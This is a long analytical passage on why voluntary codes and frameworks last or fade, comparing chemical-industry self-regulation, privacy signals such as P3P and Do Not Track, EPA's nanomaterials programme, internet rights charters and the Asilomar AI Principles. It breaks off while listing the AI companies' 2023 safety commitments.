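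If an auditor catches half of the cheats and each one caught loses 8, joining and cheating is worth 3 − (0.5 × 8) = −1. The dirty company then stays out, while the clean one still gains 2. In general, a member does better by complying than by cheating when the cost of complying is less than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from it. But a club with overly demanding standards will have few members and little effect. Coglianese and Nash found in *Government Clubs* that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) struggled with this trade-off in its own programmes.

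King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe three ways a trade association might improve its members without penalties. It can shame laggards in front of other chief executives, change what managers value, and spread good methods. Companies don't always want these methods, even when they save money. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions a project in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped Dow cut toxic emissions by 37% and save 5.6 million dollars a year. The group then approached 65 other firms about similar projects, and none accepted.

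### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. The programme's ten principles and six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

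The codes set out what companies had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had.

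King and Lenox studied emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Responsible Care included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business. Members tended to be large and well known. They were also dirtier than comparable firms, as the theory of adverse selection predicts.

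From 1990, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, although the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms that had not joined.

This is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. When the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

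Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, addressed the problem that firms choose whether to join. They looked for influences on a firm's decision that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local politics pushes Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow may become more likely to join Responsible Care, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. The New Jersey politics should not otherwise affect emissions in Louisiana, unless Dow uses its new methods there too.

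Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so on this estimate joining offset almost four years of that decline. The exact figure deserves some caution because the main estimate in an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, was not significantly different from zero. That draft used 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. Neither version found that joining reduced pollution at the average member plant.

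Accidents seem to be different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that members had fewer accidents. The likely reason is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its own production, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Even an unenforced code can help companies do something they already want to do. This fits the pattern in internet standards, where networks follow the rules that benefit them and neglect the check on forged addresses, which mostly benefits others.

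Firms also had to adopt the programme to stay in the industry's main lobbying group, which gave them a reason to join that was unrelated to chemicals or safety. In the earlier draft, belonging to that group before Responsible Care began raised an otherwise average plant's chance of being in the programme from 7% to 40%. Some dirty firms that seem to have joined to hide behind the code may therefore have joined only to keep their lobbying representation.

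### Audits and expulsion

Other trade associations copied Responsible Care, with different arrangements for checking compliance. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* compared several of these programmes as they stood around 2000.

| Programme | Members | Outside checks | Penalty for falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Chemical manufacturers | Optional; about half had undergone one | Pressure from other members |
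| Responsible Distribution Process | Chemical distributors | Compulsory | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Forest and paper companies | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence | Textile manufacturers | None yet | No formal penalty |

The distributors' association was the strictest about checks. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and it later expelled nine more that refused an inspection. It was strict because distributors wanted a single audit that all their suppliers would accept. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to inspect their distributors, and each manufacturer did so in its own way.

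Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash's *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) compared firms that joined four trade-association programmes with firms in the same industries that stayed out. It concluded that programmes tend to attract the more polluting firms unless they can credibly expel members who break the rules. The result fits the theory well, but with only four programmes it is hard to separate the effect of expulsion from other differences between industries such as paper and chemicals. The result also doesn't show whether members improve after joining.

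The best-known programme with outside audits is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management that the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996. A facility must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct the problems it finds. The standard does not set limits on pollution. Setting up the system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and certified facilities undergo a new audit every year.

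Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in violation, and controlled for its record in 1995 and 1996, before the standard could have had much effect. They estimated that certification cut the time in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

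The raw difference was much smaller. Certified facilities were in violation 11.4% of the time, and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical model, which corrects for the kinds of facility that chose to join. The correction is reasonable, because facilities with middling records were more likely to seek certification than those with perfect or terrible ones. But it partly relies on the debatable assumption that a facility's emissions affect its legal record only by changing how likely it is to join. Potoski and Prakash also measured compliance with the law, not pollution, so their result does not directly contradict the findings on Responsible Care.

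They suspect that audits discouraged deliberate cheating, while the management system helped companies that had broken the law through ignorance, but they could not test the two effects separately. Evidence from China supports the idea that checking discourages cheating. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) found that ISO-certified firms chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected customers to impose.

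Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep promises to police themselves. They followed American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to self-policing under an EPA policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were the least reliable.

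Selection could explain part of this, because regulators presumably threaten the companies they already distrust. Still, the findings are useful for designing programmes, because regular inspection of a whole industry seems to support sincere promises, while a direct threat to one company may only lead it to sign without intending to comply.

### The threat of legislation

Many voluntary programmes began when an industry feared a new law. Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 million dollars, and self-regulation would reduce the chance of its passing from 60% to 20%. Self-regulation is worth up to 40 million dollars to the industry. If legislators lose interest and the chance falls to 10% even without self-regulation, self-regulation is worth at most 10 million. By this reasoning, companies should do less as the threat recedes and stop when it is gone.

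In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) modelled consumers who must spend time and money to get political action, which companies can prevent by adopting voluntary restrictions just attractive enough that consumers don't bother. They then used membership of conservation groups in each American state as a measure of the political threat, and found that toxic emissions fell more where membership was higher. Innes and Sam (2008) similarly found that companies were more likely to join 33/50, an EPA programme to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals, in states with more environmentalists. Neither result proves that companies feared a law, because they may have feared bad publicity, or their own employees may have shared local opinion.

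After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, thought it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. The threat of regulatory action was unusually strong because the commission could act without a new statute. There were also few companies to watch, and regulation limited the competition between them.

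A programme without such backing did worse. In an American climate programme of the 1990s, electric utilities promised to limit their carbon dioxide emissions at a time when Congress was unlikely to require it. Potoski and Prakash cite a study which found that participants cut emissions no more than other utilities. But the wider evidence is mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found voluntary programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or worse, with studies of 33/50 in both groups.

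Nearly all of this evidence compares companies or states, so it shows little about what happens within one programme as a threat fades. Gellman and Dixon's history of American internet privacy codes fits the prediction. Industry groups wrote codes while legislation seemed likely and lost interest afterwards. The DNA guidelines fit less well, because NIH's committee kept the penalties in 1982, years after the bills of 1977 had failed. By then, universities' reason to comply was NIH's grants rather than the threat of a law from Congress.

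Responsible Care does not fit neatly either, because the association was still making the programme stricter in 2000, when the fear that followed Bhopal had surely weakened. In 1996 it set a deadline for putting every practice into effect, and in 2000 it began ranking members against each other on part of their performance. In 2002 it responded to Lenox's criticism by telling the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 all members needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

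New threats may account for some of this. After the attacks of September 2001, senators proposed a law on security at chemical plants, which would explain why security came first. Customers also mattered, because in 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need ISO 14001 certificates, and the chemical association had to persuade them that Responsible Care was just as good. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King claims that his research with Lenox also helped to change the programme, and he cites a federal report.

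Over decades, a large customer may be a better enforcer than a legislature. Members of Congress move on to other subjects, but a car company renews its contracts every few years and can check the certificate each time. Nash similarly suggested that codes may work best when large, well-known businesses impose them on the companies they trade with.

### Surviving without working

A voluntary programme can evidently survive without being effective. Responsible Care did little or nothing measurable to reduce pollution in its first decade, yet by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted some version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

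In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox examined why firms kept supporting Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. Either members received a benefit that outsiders did not, or they wanted to keep alive an institution that helped the whole industry, including firms that contributed nothing. Ten years of data fitted the second explanation better. A company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it may gain from supporting a programme even when others take advantage of it. A programme with a few such backers can last a long time without changing what most of its members do.

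International organisations offer the best comparison with a larger sample. *Death of international organizations*, by the Cambridge political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, found that more than a third had ceased to exist. Her *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021) found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of death. Such shocks were more likely to end organisations that were new, had few members or lacked a central structure such as a permanent secretariat.

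Counting only the programmes that formally ended understates how many failed. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined international economic organisations and classed only about half as fully alive. More than a third were "zombies", which still operated to some degree but made little progress towards their goals. These zombies resemble the OECD instruments that stayed in force for years without any follow-up.

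Some of these findings probably apply to principles that have no organisation. A new text should also be vulnerable, because nobody has yet built it into contracts, software or training. Wide membership should help, since no single departure can end it. If one search engine had abandoned robots.txt in 2005, website owners would still have written the file for the others.

The finding about central structure is harder to apply to principles. An organisation needs money and staff, and its members can save both by closing it. Principles cost nothing to leave on a website, so nobody has to decide to withdraw them. They can also outlive the committee that wrote them, as the Fair Information Practices and the DNA guidelines did. Principles should be less likely than organisations to be formally ended and more likely to become zombies, which still exist but are little used. A permanent staff matters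 more for keeping principles in use than for preserving the text.

### Do lasting rules ask for very little?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom proposed the strongest rival to all these explanations in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were responding to scholars of international law, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states obey most treaties most of the time although hardly anyone punishes violations. The Chayeses inferred that enforcement matters little, and that states break rules mostly because the rules are unclear or the states lack the means to comply.

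Downs and his colleagues replied that states may obey treaties because treaties seldom require much of them. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs no enforcement, since no state is tempted to break it. A deep one offers larger gains from cooperation but usually also larger gains from cheating.

The example of two companies crawling the same website shows why. They would keep their agreement if the chance of another round was at least one third. Suppose a more ambitious agreement would give each company 6 points a round instead of 3, but a company that cheated would get 12 points once instead of 4, and still 1 a round after that. The chance of another round would then have to be at least (12 − 6)/(12 − 1), or about 55%. The more ambitious agreement is therefore harder to sustain, and without stronger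 enforcement only the less ambitious one may survive.

The same reasoning applies to soft law. *The role of self-regulation*, from the trade publication edie, warns that voluntary programmes may meet their goals because the goals are modest. If undemanding rules annoy nobody, they will also last longest, and a study of surviving rules will mostly cover undemanding ones. The Fair Information Practices, for example, replaced a demand for consent with a looser test of compatibility, and states readily reaffirm cyber norms that demand little of them.

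The first of several good replies is that people sometimes obey expensive rules. Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compared two international rules against oil pollution from tankers. Captains widely ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching. But owners almost always complied with a later rule that required separate ballast-water tanks on new tankers, although the tanks were expensive and didn't increase profits. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain one that didn't. Downs and his colleagues could fairly answer that detention is enforcement. Both sides could then agree that a demanding rule can last if violations are easy to see and somebody can respond to them.

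Another reply is that a rule can be valuable even if it is easy to follow. Once the internet existed, using its protocols was a very small burden for a network compared with being cut off, and the benefit of everyone using the same ones was enormous. Depth is therefore a poor measure of a rule meant to coordinate people who already want the same thing.

Modest commitments may also become stricter over time. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required rich countries to halve their use of certain chemicals by the end of the century, and within three years governments had agreed to phase them out. Responsible Care went from self-assessment to compulsory certification. Following the privacy principles took mostly administrative effort in 1973, and breaking them can now bring large fines in Europe. In these cases the undemanding text survived long enough for people to build on it, but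 many other texts stayed undemanding.

High compliance does not show that a rule is effective, because members may comply just as often with a shallow one. Researchers also need to estimate what members would have done without the rule. In a 2000 study of the International Monetary Fund, Beth Simmons found that governments which formally promised not to restrict foreign payments mostly kept their word. Jana von Stein reanalysed the question in 2005 and found that most of the promise's apparent effect arose because the governments that made it had largely been ready to keep it anyway.

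A second kind of evidence comes from cases where a rule suddenly becomes harder to follow. If people obeyed only because it was easy, they should then leave, cheat or reinterpret the rule, but most should stay if something else holds them to it. When the 4C coffee scheme seems to have tightened its standard, the certified area fell sharply. When robots.txt began to keep AI companies from material they wanted, several decided that it did not apply to some of their bots. Both cases favour the view of Downs and his colleagues that people obey when it is easy to do so.

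The DNA guidelines are the clearest counterexample. With their federal grants at stake, universities adopted the strict 1976 version even though it delayed research that scientists badly wanted to do. But NIH soon relaxed it, so even this case can't show that a burdensome rule would have lasted for decades.

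## Voluntary frameworks that faded, and what they lacked

One way to test the explanations is to compare a framework that faded with a very similar one that lasted. If both had a feature, that feature was not enough to make a framework last. Four such pairs cannot prove any explanation, because the frameworks in each pair differ in several ways, but they can provide evidence against some.

### P3P: privacy policies for browsers to read

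In the mid-1990s Congress and the FTC were taking an interest in online privacy, and few people expected consumers to read a long policy on every website. One answer was the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). A website would put a file at a standard address, stating in a fixed vocabulary what data it collected, why, and who else received the data. The visitor's browser would compare the file with her preferences and could then warn her or refuse the site's cookies, the small files that let websites and advertisers recognise a returning visitor.

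The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's standards, began formal work on P3P in 1997 and published the specification in 2002. In *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012), Lorrie Faith Cranor, a computer scientist who helped create P3P, argues that the largest obstacle was the lack of a reason to adopt it, rather than the technology. By 2002, government pressure had eased and most companies had lost interest. The working group closed in 2006 because too few companies took part, leaving a revised version unfinished.

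Websites did face one penalty for ignoring P3P. Internet Explorer 6, part of by far the most popular browser family of the time, blocked some cookies unless the site sent an acceptable summary of its P3P policy. By 2006, about a quarter of popular websites and 11% of a random sample had adopted P3P. But the browser only checked the summary for combinations of codes on a list of unacceptable practices, so a site could pass by sending nonsense. Amazon's summary consisted of the invented code "AMZN", and Facebook's at one point read "HONK".

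Cranor and her colleagues collected P3P summaries from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same faulty text from a Microsoft support page and some blogs, which recommended it to stop the browser from blocking cookies. The sites with errors included 134 with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, which admitted it did not routinely check P3P. The FTC could perhaps have treated a false summary as deception, but by June 2012 it had brought no public case over one.

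A legal mandate did not keep P3P in use either. A 2002 statute required US federal agencies to publish their privacy policies in a machine-readable format, and the World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* notes that only P3P met the requirement. Microsoft dropped support for it in Windows 10, and W3C declared it obsolete in 2018.

People may have wanted privacy information. In one experiment Cranor describes, 89 participants used their own credit cards to buy two products through a search engine. Most bought from the cheapest shop when the results showed no privacy ratings, but a significant number paid more to buy from a shop with a better privacy policy when ratings were included. This was a laboratory study with carefully arranged prices, but it counts against the idea that P3P failed only because nobody cared.

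With both P3P and robots.txt, site owners publish a small file for other people's software to read. Owners use robots.txt to state what they want from others, whereas they used P3P to describe their own conduct. An honest description could lead browsers to block the cookies that their advertising depended on. Cranor thinks this would probably have happened to Facebook if it had translated its real policy into P3P.

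### Do Not Track and the dispute over defaults

Do Not Track was a single browser setting that, once turned on, sent every website a signal asking it not to track the user. FTC staff endorsed the idea in December 2010. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari supported it by April 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012. In September 2011, W3C set up a working group to define the signal and what a website should do on receiving it. The finished text, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), defines a set of practices to which a website "may claim adherence", so no website had to commit to them.

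Advertisers were willing to cooperate at first. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the main American advertising associations, promised at a White House event that its members would honour a browser signal if users had chosen to send it. That May, Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would send the signal by default.

Advertisers objected that a default setting was Microsoft's choice, not the user's. Some engineers agreed, and one of the specification's editors wrote a patch that made Apache, a widely used web server, ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Privacy advocates could reply that users had not chosen to be tracked either.

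Money explains much of the dispute. Suppose an advertising company earns 100 when it can track all its users, and half as much per user from those it cannot track (the numbers are invented). If 10% of users send the signal, honouring it costs the company 5. If 60% send it, the cost is 30. If the company expects to lose 10 from bad publicity and new laws by ignoring the signal, it will honour it in the first case but not in the second. Advertisers could therefore afford to keep their promise only while few people used the setting.

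The Alliance left the working group in September 2013. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that Peter Swire, a co-chairman who had left the same month, was among those who doubted the project's prospects. It also reports that the group polled its members on whether to go on, and that Microsoft was among those in favour. The group continued for more than five years. Microsoft stopped sending the signal by default in 2015, but the advertisers did not return.

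According to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page, the group closed on 17 January 2019 because too few companies had deployed the Do Not Track standard or planned to. Group members later wrote in a short draft explanation that too few W3C members had been willing to implement it. Wendy Seltzer of W3C suggested that too few websites had been willing. Her version fits the history better, since all the major browsers had sent the Do Not Track signal for years.

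Do Not Track had a working group, a regulator's support and the backing of large software companies, all of which robots.txt lacked for most of its history. Robots.txt still did far better for two decades, because search engines wanted continued access to websites and site owners could see in their own records whether a crawler had obeyed. People who sent a Do Not Track signal could not see what an advertising company did with their data, and the company did not need their goodwill. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, took part in the Do Not Track negotiations. In a passage quoted by Secure Privacy, a company that sells consent software, he concluded that the signal could have succeeded only if advertisers had expected something worse if they failed to agree.

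Browser makers later moved from asking websites not to track users to restricting tracking themselves. Safari began restricting tracking cookies in 2017, and Firefox blocked many of them by default from 2019. Apple removed the Do Not Track setting from Safari in 2019, partly because trackers could use the signal to tell users apart.

### Global Privacy Control

While the Do Not Track group was still working, MediaPost's *Professor* reported Cranor's warning that the effort might fail without new laws. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, comes close to testing her prediction. Browser makers, publishers and privacy groups launched it in 2020. Like Do Not Track, it is a single setting that the browser sends to every site. Users who turn it on are asking for somewhat less, mainly that businesses not sell their data or share it for targeted advertising.

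California's privacy law gives people the right to opt out of such sales, and the state treats the signal as a valid opt-out. According to IDESG's wiki page *Do Not Track*, the instruction that businesses must support it dates from July 2021. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. About a dozen states now have similar rules, and from January 2027 California will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal.

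Legislation also let regulators settle the argument over defaults. Colorado's rules reject a signal that comes switched on in a pre-installed browser, but accept one from a browser that a person chose because its makers advertised it as protecting privacy. The W3C group had no authority to impose such a compromise on advertisers.

The two signals are technically so similar that the law is the most likely reason for their different outcomes, though the narrower request may also have helped. In these states the signal is no longer purely voluntary, so its success is evidence for the effectiveness of legal adoption rather than voluntary promises. The Sephora case suggests that some businesses ignored the signal even when the law required them to comply.

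### The nanomaterials programme

Nanomaterials contain structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A familiar chemical can behave differently at that size, and in the 2000s manufacturers were putting nanomaterials into sunscreen, socks and tennis rackets before anyone knew much about the risks. EPA had legal power over these materials but little information about them. Companies had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, but nanoscale titanium dioxide, for example, did not count as new because ordinary titanium dioxide was already on EPA's list.

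In January 2008 EPA launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. For the basic part, EPA asked companies to send in, within six months, what they already knew about their materials' properties, uses, hazards and safety precautions. For the in-depth part, it asked them to sponsor new safety tests. EPA consulted outside experts in public before the launch, contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the programme at more than 30 meetings.

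EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) states that 16 companies and associations had taken part by the July deadline and 29 by December, covering 123 materials, but that only four had agreed to the in-depth part. The final count was 31 companies and 132 materials, according to GAO, Congress's investigative agency. Britain opened a similar scheme in September 2006 and received only 11 submissions in more than two years, two of them from universities.

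EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. That figure is rough, because one of the two databases behind it mixed commercial products with research samples and included foreign suppliers. But companies also left out nearly two thirds of the underlying chemicals, and very few submissions included toxicity studies. EPA still called the programme successful at that stage, because the agency had learned a lot about what companies were making. It also concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their materials.

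EPA ended the programme in December 2009 because of the limited response, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011). EPA had always planned to stop in January 2010, so the programme's failure shows in its low participation rather than its short life.

Like NIH in 1976, EPA was a federal agency with a permanent staff, facing an unfamiliar hazard and taking advice from scientists. It also had regulatory powers that NIH lacked. But a manufacturer that ignored EPA's invitation faced no penalty, while a university that ignored the NIH Guidelines could lose its grants. Companies with worrying test results had the most reason to stay out, since joining could bring trouble. EPA used the submissions to identify several companies that should already have filed legal notices about their carbon nanotubes and similar materials.

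The two programmes also addressed different groups, and manufacturers may be harder to persuade than universities. The closest comparison is with the 51 companies that had registered biosafety committees with NIH by 1983. They too were free to stay out, but the drug companies among them had product approvals at stake, and EPA offered nothing comparable.

Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, points out that a range of stakeholders had urged EPA in 2005 to run the voluntary programme only while it prepared compulsory reporting rules, and to limit the basic part to six months. EPA started the programme without the rules. Companies that doubted in 2008 that compulsory rules would come soon were right. EPA sent a proposal to the White House budget office in 2010, published one in 2015 and issued the final rule in January 2017, then postponed its effective date from May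 to August of that year.

### Internet bills of rights

For about two decades, campaigners, governments and companies have written charters of rights for the internet. Some apply familiar rights, such as privacy and free expression, to life online, while others add new ones. The Universal Declaration of Digital Rights, which the free-speech organisation Article 19 drew up in 2017, includes rights to anonymity, to encryption and to hack. Many charters also place duties directly on technology companies, which international human rights law does not do.

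Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, describes a movement that grew after each scandal and then lost momentum. The largest recent wave followed Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013. The next year Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, called for an online Magna Carta. The resulting Contract for the Web appeared in November 2019 with nine principles for governments, companies and citizens. More than 150 organisations backed it, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, but by Yilma's account it has since "faded into the background".

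Yilma blames the lack of an institution that could coordinate the charters, settle what they meant and keep working on them once public attention moved on. New authors mostly started afresh instead of building on earlier texts. The OECD privacy guidelines of 1980 support his explanation. They were just as general and also had no penalties, but they came from a permanent organisation whose member governments could review them and pass laws at home.

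The lack of a permanent organisation only partly explains why these frameworks faded. The Contract for the Web had one, the World Wide Web Foundation, which Berners-Lee had co-founded and which survived until 2024. The OECD had permanent staff, but it also had members that wanted data to cross borders, and many of them had already passed similar privacy laws. The post-Snowden charters asked governments to give up surveillance they valued. A secretariat would have helped the campaigners keep going, but probably would not have changed those governments' minds.

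The charters are also evidence that wide participation is not enough to make a framework last. Yilma praises the movement for opening its drafting to many groups, sometimes including the general public. Inclusive adoption seems to help constitutions last, but constitutions already have courts and officials to apply them.

Brazil is the main exception. Its Marco Civil da Internet began as something like a bill of rights, with a public consultation in 2009, then stalled in Congress from 2011. After the disclosures showed that American intelligence had spied on President Dilma Rousseff, she declared the bill urgent, and it became law in April 2014. The American Privacy Act passed in much the same way, with a text ready when a surveillance scandal gave politicians a reason to use it. Most other charters appeared only after the scandal and came from groups that could not legislate.

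It is unclear whether the rest of the movement failed, because Yilma did not count how many charters people still use. He thinks they may have influenced UN resolutions that call on technology companies to respect privacy. But some of the rights in the charters already had legal backing. Germany's constitutional court, for example, recognised a right to the integrity and confidentiality of computer systems in 2008, before several charters included it. When a similar right later appears in a law, it is hard to know whether the charters or earlier legal sources influenced it.

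### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and others to the same conference centre that had hosted the DNA scientists in 1975. They produced 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. Five concern research, 13 ethics and values, and five longer-term issues. Under two of the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Several thousand people signed, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

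People still cite these principles. Yilma notes that many scholars credit the conference with the first set of AI principles, although a British research council had published principles for robotics in 2010. In 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution that supported all 23 but created no duties. The same year AI4People, a European group of ethicists and policy specialists, combined them with five other sources to produce its own shorter list.

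It is harder to find anyone who changed course because of them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute quoted the principles in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to the letter, AI laboratories were not doing the careful planning set out in the principles and were in an "out-of-control race". The Institute was not neutral, since it was campaigning for a pause, but it had no obvious reason to understate the influence of its own principles.

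The DNA scientists of 1975 told biologists what kind of laboratory each type of experiment needed. An AI researcher reading the 2017 AI principles could not tell whether a test was thorough enough or a project was cutting corners. The general wording made it easier for 90% of a varied group to agree, but it left almost nothing to check.

Even precise principles would have needed someone to apply them. NIH had a committee ready to maintain the DNA rules and paid for much of the research they covered. The Future of Life Institute still exists and has funded AI safety research, but it set up no committee to interpret or revise the principles and paid for only a tiny part of the field. Better organisation could have produced a committee but not a funder like NIH, because competing companies were already paying for much of the most advanced AI research.

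### Replaced or dropped?

A framework can also disappear because it succeeded. The 1974 pause on DNA experiments ended when written rules replaced it, as the scientists who proposed it had asked. Judging frameworks only by whether their texts survive would wrongly count it as a failure.

The nanomaterials programme was partly replaced by law and partly a failure. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) replaced the basic part. It requires companies to report much the same information, and exempts whatever they had already submitted voluntarily. EPA expected this to take industry about 360,000 hours in the first year, which helps to explain why so few companies had volunteered. The rule does not require new tests, the main request of the in-depth part, so that part failed without being replaced.

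The privacy signals have a similarly mixed record. Global Privacy Control covers part of what Do Not Track was meant to do, and cookie blocking achieved some of the rest without anyone's consent. P3P's central idea, a standard description of what a company does with data, returned in December 2020, when Apple began requiring privacy labels for apps in its store. The labels share P3P's main weakness, because developers fill them in themselves, and within weeks a Washington Post columnist found that several were false.

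When a mandatory rule replaces a voluntary programme, that does not prove the programme helped. EPA said its programme had taught it how to design reporting requirements. But spending two years waiting for volunteers may also delay a law. The final rule came seven years after the programme ended, so it is hard to give the programme much credit.

### Which explanations survive

The table shows whether each of the four comparisons supports each explanation. "For" means the pair supports the explanation, and "against" means the faded framework also had the supposed advantage or the surviving one lacked it.

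| Explanation | Browser signals and robots.txt | Nanomaterials programme and NIH Guidelines | Internet bills of rights and OECD guidelines | Asilomar AI Principles and NIH Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | No test | No test | Against | Against |
| Standing body | Against | Against | For, with doubts | For |
| Sanction held by someone else | For, from Global Privacy Control | For | Against | For |
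| Gain from following the rule | For | For | For | Unclear |
| Outside checks | For, from P3P | No test | No test | No test |
| Low cost of following it | For | Against | Unclear | Against |

General wording is the weakest explanation for why some principles lasted. It may make a text easier to copy, as it did for the privacy principles, but the bills of rights and the Asilomar AI Principles were also worded generally, and they faded. A standing body seems useful for keeping a text up to date and in people's minds, but W3C's working group and EPA's staff could not persuade companies to act against their interests.

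Sanctions and self-interest do the most to keep voluntary principles in use, and each can partly replace the other. Robots.txt needed no formal penalty while search engines gained from obeying it, and the NIH Guidelines could be burdensome and still last because grants depended on them. P3P shows that a sanction works only if someone checks what people do. Internet Explorer penalized sites for sending the wrong codes, so sites changed the codes without changing their privacy practices.

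How little a set of principles requires of its signers explains less about whether it lasts than Downs and his colleagues' argument would suggest. It does help explain why advertisers retreated from Do Not Track once the signal seemed likely to become common. But endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles required almost nothing of signers, and the strict DNA rules of 1976 affected research far more, so undemanding principles seem to survive mainly as texts.

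In all four pairs, the survivor also had backers with a reason to want it followed and some power over the people it addressed. Website owners could shut out a crawler, NIH could stop a grant, and OECD governments could pass laws. Web users and campaigners had a reason but no such power, and EPA did not use its power in time. This pattern comes from cases whose outcomes were already known, so it needs testing on frameworks whose outcomes are still uncertain.

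## AI companies' safety promises from 2023 to 2026

It is too early to know how long AI companies' safety promises will last. The oldest are a little over three years old, and companies were still signing new ones in December 2026. But several companies have already weakened the most demanding promise, to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe enough. This is some early evidence of what happens when soft law for AI becomes hard to comply with.

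### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple joined in July 2024. In paraphrase, they promised to:

- have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behaviour before release, a practice called red-teaming;
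- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model;
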